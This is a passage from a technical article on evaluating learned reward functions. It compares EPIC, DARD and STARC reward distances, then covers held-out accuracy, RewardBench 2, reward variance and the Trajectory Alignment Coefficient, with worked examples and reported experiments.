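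The best policy under R₁ always takes a, while the best policy under R₂ always takes b. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite order, so W is 1, its maximum. The table shows the canonical forms of both rewards, computed with all states and actions equally likely for EPIC and with a random policy for VAL.

| Action and landing state | R₁ | R₂ | EPIC form of R₁ | EPIC form of R₂ | VAL form of R₁ | VAL form of R₂ |
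|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, X | 101 | 99 | 100.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| a, Y | −99 | −101 | −99.5 | −100.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| b, X | −100 | −100 | −100.5 | −99.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| b, Y | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The EPIC forms have a correlation of 0.99995, which gives a distance of 0.005. DARD gives the same distance, because every move is equally likely to lead to either state. The VAL forms are exact opposites, so a STARC metric gives the maximum distance, which is 1 if we use L2 norms and halve the result.

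Soundness would require U to be at least 1 / 0.005 = 200 here. If we replace the rewards of 100 with 10,000, the EPIC distance falls to 0.00005 and U would need to be at least 20,000. No constant is large enough for all such pairs, so EPIC is not sound. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, any distance that follows the three steps but removes only shaping is unsound for the same reason.

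The example is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, 16K‖R‖₂ × D_EPIC / (1 − γ). With uniform coverage and both starting states equally likely, K is 2. The root mean square of R₁ is about 100, so the bound is 16 / (1 − γ). The actual regret is 1 / (1 − γ), which is the entire range of returns. Increasing the example's large rewards lowers the distance but raises ‖R₁‖₂ by the same factor, so the bound stays at 16 times the range and excludes no possible regret.

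Skalse's team also prove a stronger version of this bound. For any two policies where R̂ rates the second at least as high as the first, regret is at most a constant times ‖R‖₂ × D_EPIC. The same constant works for all transition probabilities, whereas the U in the definition of soundness may change with the environment.

EPIC is not complete either. The earlier pair of rewards that swap values of 1 and 0.5 for one action order all policies identically in every environment, yet their EPIC distance is 0.36 with two actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.9. Larger errors are possible if we fix the transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that S′-redistribution alone can produce two rewards with an EPIC distance as close to 1 as we like.

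### Rewards as directions

A policy's occupancy measure gives its discounted visits to every transition, and we can treat it as a point in space. The policy's value is the sum of these visits weighted by reward, so a reward defines a direction in the same space, and the best policy is the one whose point lies furthest in that direction.

If the agent starts in X in the two-state environment with γ = 0.5, the occupancy measures of all policies form a triangle. Its corners correspond to the policies of always staying in X, moving to Y and staying there, and alternating between the two. As we saw earlier, these policies have values of 0, 1 and 1.33 under R. In general, the occupancy measures form a flat-sided shape with S × (A − 1) dimensions, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

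Only the part of a reward that lies within the dimensions of this shape can affect the order of policies. Shaping and S′-redistribution add components at right angles to the shape, which change every policy's value by the same amount. In the ±100 example, the large rewards are at right angles to the shape and make up most of R₁ and R₂. The full EPIC directions are therefore only 0.6 degrees apart, even though their components within the shape's dimensions are 180 degrees apart. A STARC metric removes the components at right angles before measuring the distance between rewards.

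The relation between distance and regret is easier to see if the shape is a disc, although a real one has corners. One STARC metric removes the component of each reward at right angles to the shape, scales both results to an L2 norm of 1 and halves the L2 distance between them. If θ is the angle between the scaled rewards, the STARC distance is sin(θ/2).

| Angle | STARC distance | Worst-case regret | Regret if both rewards are fully optimised |
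|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.087 | 0.174 | 0.008 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Worst-case regret is sin θ up to 90 degrees and 1 beyond that. It therefore lies between one and two times the distance, so on a disc the metric is sound with U = 2 and complete with L = 1.

### Why every STARC metric is sound and complete

Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC metrics are both sound and complete, for any finite environment in which the agent can reach every state. The proof of soundness has three steps:

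1. If two standardised rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same value under both.
2. If these values differ by at most ε for every policy, and R̂ rates π′ at least as high as π, then switching from π to π′ loses at most 2ε under the standardised R.
3. Converting back to the original scale multiplies this loss by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most a constant times the range of returns.

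EPIC fails at the third step. Its canonical reward still contains the ±100 terms, so the norm of that reward can be very large even when the range of returns is very small. In a STARC metric, a canonical reward that gives every policy the same value must be zero everywhere. The range of returns is then a norm on canonical rewards, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space differ by at most a constant factor.

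The proof of completeness first shows that a large distance implies a large angle between the two rewards within the shape. The shape has some thickness in each of its dimensions, so it contains a small ball. A line can be drawn through the middle of this ball along which R̂ stays constant. The policies at the line's two ends are equally good under R̂, but their values under R differ in proportion to the sine of the angle.

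It follows that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards order all policies identically, and that any two sound and complete distances are the same up to constant factors. For example, if W is at least 0.5d₁ and at most 3d₂, then d₁ is at most 6d₂. The researchers conclude that this essentially settles how to measure the distance between rewards.

That claim depends on accepting the paper's definition of regret, and constant factors can matter in practice. With 4,096 transitions, the L1 norm can be up to 64 times the L2 norm, and with a million, up to 1,000 times. Two STARC metrics may therefore rank learned rewards differently. Constants this large may also make a guarantee too loose to certify anything, as with EPIC's bound.

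### Tests in random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics, including regret. The others were combinations of six ways to canonicalise (including none), up to seven ways to normalise and six ways to measure distance. The researchers generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards, moved from the first reward to the second in 16 steps, and compared the first with the reward at every step, which gave 49,152 comparisons in total. Without these steps, almost all the comparisons would have been between nearly orthogonal rewards.

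The table shows how strongly each distance correlated with regret. "VAL without averaging" adds the value terms but skips the average over next states, so it removes only shaping.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norms | L1 norms | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
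| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

With L2 norms in both steps, as in the original EPIC and DARD, the STARC metric is clearly better. VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. But part of the lead over the published versions comes from the choice of norms. DARD with the best norms reaches 0.861, slightly above STARC with L2 norms. The highest score, 0.876, belongs to a distance that isn't strictly a STARC metric and whose norm is weighted by the transition probabilities, so it gives no weight to impossible transitions and little to unlikely ones. Depending on the norms, the STARC metrics' own correlations range from 0.707 to 0.873, even though the metrics are all equivalent up to constants.

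The experiment probably favours STARC. Most of the random rewards vary independently across next states, so they contain a lot of the variation that averaging removes. If each action had only one possible outcome, averaging would affect only the rewards of impossible transitions. The experiment also measured regret between optimal policies rather than the worst-case regret in the theorems, so it tests whether the distances are useful in practice but not how tight the bounds are.

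### A test with continuous states

V_π is too hard to compute exactly in large environments. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Skalse's team trained a neural network to estimate V_π for a random policy, and estimated the norms from sampled transitions. They used L2 norms and did not halve the distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Correct distance | Estimated distance |
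|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a weaker pull towards a second target | Not known, but should be small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances rank the rewards correctly, but their values are inaccurate. The shaped reward is equivalent to the true one, so its distance should be zero, but the estimate is nearly half the maximum. The researchers think the cause is noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. Errors in the value function may also contribute, because the shaping cancels only if the network reproduces the random potential accurately.

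An evaluator who found a distance of 0.90 could not tell whether the learned reward was equivalent to the true one or seriously wrong. The estimates may still be useful for ranking learned rewards, although the gap between the second-target reward and the random one is small. EPIC did much better on a similar check in the PointMass task, where two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance below 0.001. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but EPIC avoids one source of error by averaging rewards directly instead of learning a value function.

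### Cost, dynamics and the choice of regret

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, the paper that introduced SRRD, objects to STARC's reliance on value functions. Comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid training a policy, but estimating a value function can take a similar amount of computation. The paper also calls STARC's correlation with regret only "marginally tighter" than that of EPIC and DARD. Evaluating one fixed policy is usually easier than finding a good one, because it requires no exploration and the policy doesn't change during estimation. But the evaluator needs a separate value function for every reward, and the Reacher results suggest that an inaccurate one can make the comparison unreliable.

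STARC also depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because VAL requires only samples of next states, which are always available in ordinary reinforcement learning. In offline evaluation, the evaluator can't draw new samples. Choosing the behaviour policy as the fixed policy makes the value function easier to estimate, since the logs show what happens when that policy acts. The average over next states is harder to estimate, because logs with continuous states rarely contain the same state and action twice. In the ±100 example, using only the one recorded outcome would leave the large rewards in place. A regression that predicts the average from similar states could remove them, but it would introduce errors.

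The dependence on dynamics is also a problem if the environment changes. In the ±100 example, suppose every move lands in X 60% of the time instead of 50%. Action a then earns 21 on average under R₁ and 19 under R₂, and b earns −20 under both. The two rewards order all policies identically, so their STARC distance is 0. They order policies differently only if the chance of landing in X is between 49.75% and 50.25%. EPIC's distance of 0.005 is badly misleading at exactly 50%, but it is a fair summary of almost every other environment of this kind. A developer who doesn't know where a reward will be used may reasonably prefer EPIC, or calculate STARC distances for several plausible environments.

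Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strict. In the disc example, rewards 10 degrees apart have a worst-case regret of 0.174, but full optimisation loses only 0.008. A STARC metric treats all disagreements between policies as potentially important, including those between two poor policies that training may never produce. This strictness is appropriate if the developer doesn't know how training will go or where it will stop, but excessive if the developer can count on finding an optimal policy, as outcomes A, B and C show. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive distances.

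Like EPIC, STARC needs a reference reward. Yu and colleagues recommend such distances for offline evaluation when the dataset includes the true rewards.

### What STARC implies about learning from demonstrations

So far, the clearest use of STARC has been in theory. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* analyzes how far a learned reward can be from the true one when the learner's model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong. EPIC would be of little use here because demonstrations don't determine S′-redistribution, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards could be close to 1 even if the model were exactly right. STARC ignores differences due to S′-redistribution.

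With an incorrect model, the results are bleak. If the learner assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the demonstrator's, it cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, on the scale from 0 to 1. The same is true if it assumes slightly wrong transition probabilities. (The paper describes a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by its formula 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees and a right angle to 0.71.)

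Suppose we add 990 to the reward for the first step of a two-step route and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second. If the demonstrator's γ is 0.99, these changes cancel, so they don't affect the demonstrations. At a γ of 0.98, they add 990 − 980 = 10 to the value of the route. Larger changes of this kind can make the route look as good or as bad as we like, however slightly the two discount factors differ.

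Some mistakes do less damage. One common model assumes that people choose better actions more often, with a "temperature" that controls how random their choices are. The learner can be wrong about the temperature by any amount and still recover a reward that ranks policies correctly.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. Rewards of 990 and −1,000 that nearly cancel are unlikely to describe anyone's preferences, and a learner that favours simple rewards might never produce them. The paper suggests that restricting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward stays in the set.

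Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis and consider using a learned reward in a new environment. They point out that how accurate the reward must be depends on why it is being learned. An inaccurate reward is acceptable for imitating the demonstrator as long as it leads to the right behaviour, but finding out what the demonstrator wants requires a learned reward close to the true one.

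## Testing a learned reward on ranked pairs and trajectories

EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC compare R̂ with a reference reward. Developers who learn a reward usually lack one, but they often have human comparisons that they kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which R̂ ranks the pair the same way as the person, or as another label the developers trust, such as whether code passes its tests. Computing it requires no policy training and only one evaluation of R̂ per response.

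### What accuracy measures

Most research on this test concerns language models, where people compare two responses to the same prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the accuracy of R̂ on a prompt x as

acc(R̂) = Pr[ sign(R̂(x, y) − R̂(x, y′)) = sign(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)) ],

where the evaluator draws the responses y and y′ from some distribution over pairs. Since R is usually unknown, a label replaces the right-hand side.

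Accuracy doesn't measure the size of reward differences, so R̂ can be 100% accurate and still rank policies wrongly, as in the earlier example with three trajectories.

Noisy labels also limit the accuracy a learned reward can reach. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the two responses in every pair differ by 1 in true reward R, then R matches only 73% of human choices, so an accuracy of 70% would be close to the maximum.

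The result depends heavily on which pairs the evaluator draws. If R̂ is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones, its accuracy is 87% when four in five pairs are easy and 63% when one in five is. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a widely used benchmark harder by collecting new prompts and asking the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Averages also hide large differences between skills. The top model in their table scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

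One part of RewardBench 2 measures the size of differences in reward scores. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Early tests against trained policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a learned reward's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it produces in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the intended reward R, with the other nine as learned rewards R̂, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they optimised a policy for R̂ and measured its improvement under R as a fraction of the improvement from optimising for R directly.

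The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, because rewards with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. The setting may even overstate how well accuracy predicts the fraction, since the ten reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they learned from, whereas public reward models also differ in their base models, training prompts and sources of labels.

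The choice of pairs mattered here too. Accuracy was most predictive on pairs of a middling and a poor response for best-of-n sampling, and on pairs of a very good and a middling response for PPO. The researchers attribute this to PPO optimising more aggressively and moving the policy towards responses that R ranks highly, so R̂ has to be reliable among those.

With best-of-n sampling, accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with results on maths, while accuracy on the other four kinds of prompt correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, even accuracy on maths prompts correlated at only 0.15 with results on maths, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's responses to others.

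Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead of a synthetic R. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine public reward models scored them. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred one, and a response of random rank became the rejected one. They then trained nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

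Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), reached a correlation of 0.77 with these votes. The best predictor was accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human comparisons. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Ranking 20 well-known chatbots in the right order overall apparently did not matter, since its correlation with the votes was nearly zero. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, and Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

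Nine reward models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for the many metrics and categories the researchers compared. The trained models were also close in quality. The best scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap at which the better model wins about 56% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama's 1178, although the intervals overlap.

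### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues explain how even a perfectly accurate reward can be poor to train on. They define reward variance as the variance of R̂(x, y) over the policy's responses y to prompt x. It is low when R̂ scores all the policy's likely responses nearly the same.

Suppose a policy gives responses A and B with equal probability, and A is better. One reward scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the pair with 100% accuracy, but their reward variances are 0.25 and 0.000025. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, make A more likely at a rate that depends on the difference between the scores. In an idealised version without random sampling, the second reward takes 100 times as long to raise the probability of A to any given level. If training also penalises KL divergence from the initial policy with a weight of 0.05,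 the best policy under the second reward gives A only 55% of the time.

Multiplying the second reward by 100 would fix this example. Developers commonly rescale reward models to have the same overall spread, but this doesn't help if R̂ gives different rewards to responses the policy rarely produces and nearly equal rewards to its usual ones.

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance for the initial policy. The bound applies to both the intended reward and the learned one. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

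To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model as R and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five learned rewards on different mixtures of pairs, some from the policy and some from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a "compressed" version of R, which ranks all responses in the same order as R but with smaller differences between their rewards.

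| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| R | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed R | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

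The rewards ranked first and fifth swap places when the evaluator uses the policy's own responses instead of those in UltraFeedback. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the reward that is least accurate on the policy's responses.

The compressed reward raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward raised the true score more than training on R itself. After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations partly reflect the compressed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to raise the true score, so they don't imply that accuracy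 is harmful. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could fall because of overoptimisation.

High variance alone does not make a reward model good for training either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it gained the most on its own score, but not on the true score. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

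### Choosing a response and training a policy

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on both uses of a reward model. For the first, they used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average task score was 0.87.

In the second, they used 17 reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The benchmark identified the weakest reward models, but all those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies as long as they suited the policy being trained. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different model than the policy. For example, some of the highest-scoring reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct and gave poor results when used to train Tulu, although Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from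 the same Llama base. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers advise developers to train their own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the published one.

Reward variance may explain some of the lineage effect, because a reward model built from a different model than the policy may give the policy's usual responses more similar scores. It may also be less accurate on those responses.

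Accuracy can predict one use of a reward better than another because the methods depend on different information from R̂. Best-of-n sampling uses R̂ only to pick the highest-scoring response, and the DPO experiment used it only to rank 16 responses, so changing the reward differences without changing the order would affect neither. PPO also uses the size of the differences, which accuracy doesn't measure. The correlation is likely to be higher when some reward models are clearly bad, as in the experiment with flipped labels, than when all of them are good enough for training to succeed.

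Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is optimal for best-of-n sampling, but a nearly perfect one can still fail badly. R̂ ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly in the earlier example where it overrates a rare odd phrase, yet choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses is worse on average than choosing one at random. The rewards that led simulated robots to spin an arm or move a spoon past a person's mouth had also done well on held-out comparisons.

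### Rank agreement over whole trajectories

For tasks with many steps, evaluators can compare how a person and R̂ rank whole trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which applies a standard measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau-b:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs that the person and R̂ rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under R̂, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

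Suppose a person ranks three trajectories A, B, C from best to worst.

| Returns of A, B and C under R̂ | P | Q | X₀ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 2, 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10, 5, 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 0.33 means agreement on two pairs out of three. Three trajectories are far too few for a real test, because a random ranking matches the person's one time in six. For random rankings, the coefficient's standard deviation is 0.64 with three trajectories, 0.22 with 12 and 0.03 with 500.

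The coefficient can also compare probability distributions over trajectories, which may reveal an error that comparing single trajectories would miss. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, so the coefficient is 1. But a 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 4, which is higher than the reward for staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. With this gamble added to the ranking, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order and the coefficient falls to 0.67. The reward for a crash would have to be below −90 to correct the order.

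The trajectories should be varied, because a coefficient computed from only one part of the task can't reveal errors elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid where an agent has to find food and water, coefficients from 12 trajectories were highly correlated with those from 1,200, though more complicated tasks may need more trajectories.

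### Using the coefficient to choose and design rewards

In the same study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose the better of two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The researchers determined which was better by training several kinds of agent on each. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. This suggests that the coefficient predicts training results in a simple task, although the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it was free of human error.

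In a follow-up with human labels and a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the returns of the compared trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample was very small. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which with five people means that one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did.

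The follow-up also turned the coefficient into a training objective by replacing each pair's agree-or-disagree score with a smooth function of the difference in returns. In three simulated tasks, rewards trained this way matched or outperformed those trained with the usual Bradley–Terry method. A reward trained to maximise the coefficient will tend to score well on its training comparisons, so evaluators have to test it on comparisons not used in training.

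The coefficient can also save training time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for a racing game in which training a full agent takes about ten days. They calculated each reward's coefficient from earlier comparisons and trained agents only on the highest-scoring rewards. Another AI model compared videos of the agents, so the coefficient measured agreement with that model's judgements. The first round had no earlier comparisons to use, so the filter could help only in later rounds.

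In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) evaluate a learned reward with the coefficient instead of by training policies. They learn the reward from preferences between imagined trajectories, which consist only of values for features such as infection rates and the strictness of a lockdown. They then rank 500 trajectories under R̂ and a known R in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin treatment and motorway traffic.

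They defend this choice by arguing that training in these simulations takes a lot of compute and that finding an optimal policy is infeasible. They add that a trained policy shows only the behaviour that R̂ ranks highest, while the coefficient tests how R̂ ranks the whole set of trajectories. This last argument is reasonable, since a policy's return may not reveal errors in its reward. But the 500 trajectories come from successive stages of training on R, so they may leave out the harmful behaviour that a policy would discover by overoptimising R̂.

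One of their experiments also reused the test data. The researchers labeled imagined trajectories using a stand-in for R fitted to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories, so the labels already contained information from the test. A second experiment avoided this by having a language model label the pairs from a written description of the goals. With the more realistic descriptions, the coefficients for two versions of the insulin task were 0.85 and 0.89. For one version of the pandemic task, the coefficient was −0.43. That reward ranked about 70% of pairs in the wrong order, so the evaluators could reject it without training anything.

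### How these tests compare with reward distances

| Test | What the evaluator needs | Does it ignore potential shaping? | Does it limit regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on responses | Labelled pairs | Yes, if both responses answer the same prompt | No |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Ranked trajectories or labelled pairs | Yes, if the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states | Not with a finite sample |
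| EPIC | Values of R on many transitions | Yes | Upper limit for optimal policies, usually loose |
| STARC | Values of R and a model or samples of the transitions | Yes | Upper and lower limits in one environment |

A person can rank 12 trajectories in an afternoon, while an EPIC estimate may need a billion values of R. The rankings also come directly from people, so they can expose errors in a reference reward, which EPIC and STARC would treat as correct. However, the evaluator learns nothing about trajectories outside the sample, and an unreliable judge makes the result unreliable.

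**Shaping.** Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping does not change the coefficient in tasks that never end, provided that the compared trajectories share a distribution of starting states. Episode return correlation has a similar limitation. In the environment with states X and Y, the rewards R and R′ differ only by shaping, but their return correlation is 0.74 across all five of the earlier trajectories and 1 across only those that start in the same state.

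**Regret.** If someone could rank every possible distribution over trajectories from the starting states, a coefficient of 1 would mean that R̂ ranks all policies correctly. A coefficient of 1 on a finite sample doesn't guarantee this, because R̂ can have any error on trajectories outside the sample. A coefficient below 1 doesn't measure how serious the errors are. With 12 trajectories and no ties, one reversed pair gives a coefficient of 0.97, whether the two trajectories are almost equally good or one of them ends in a fatal crash.
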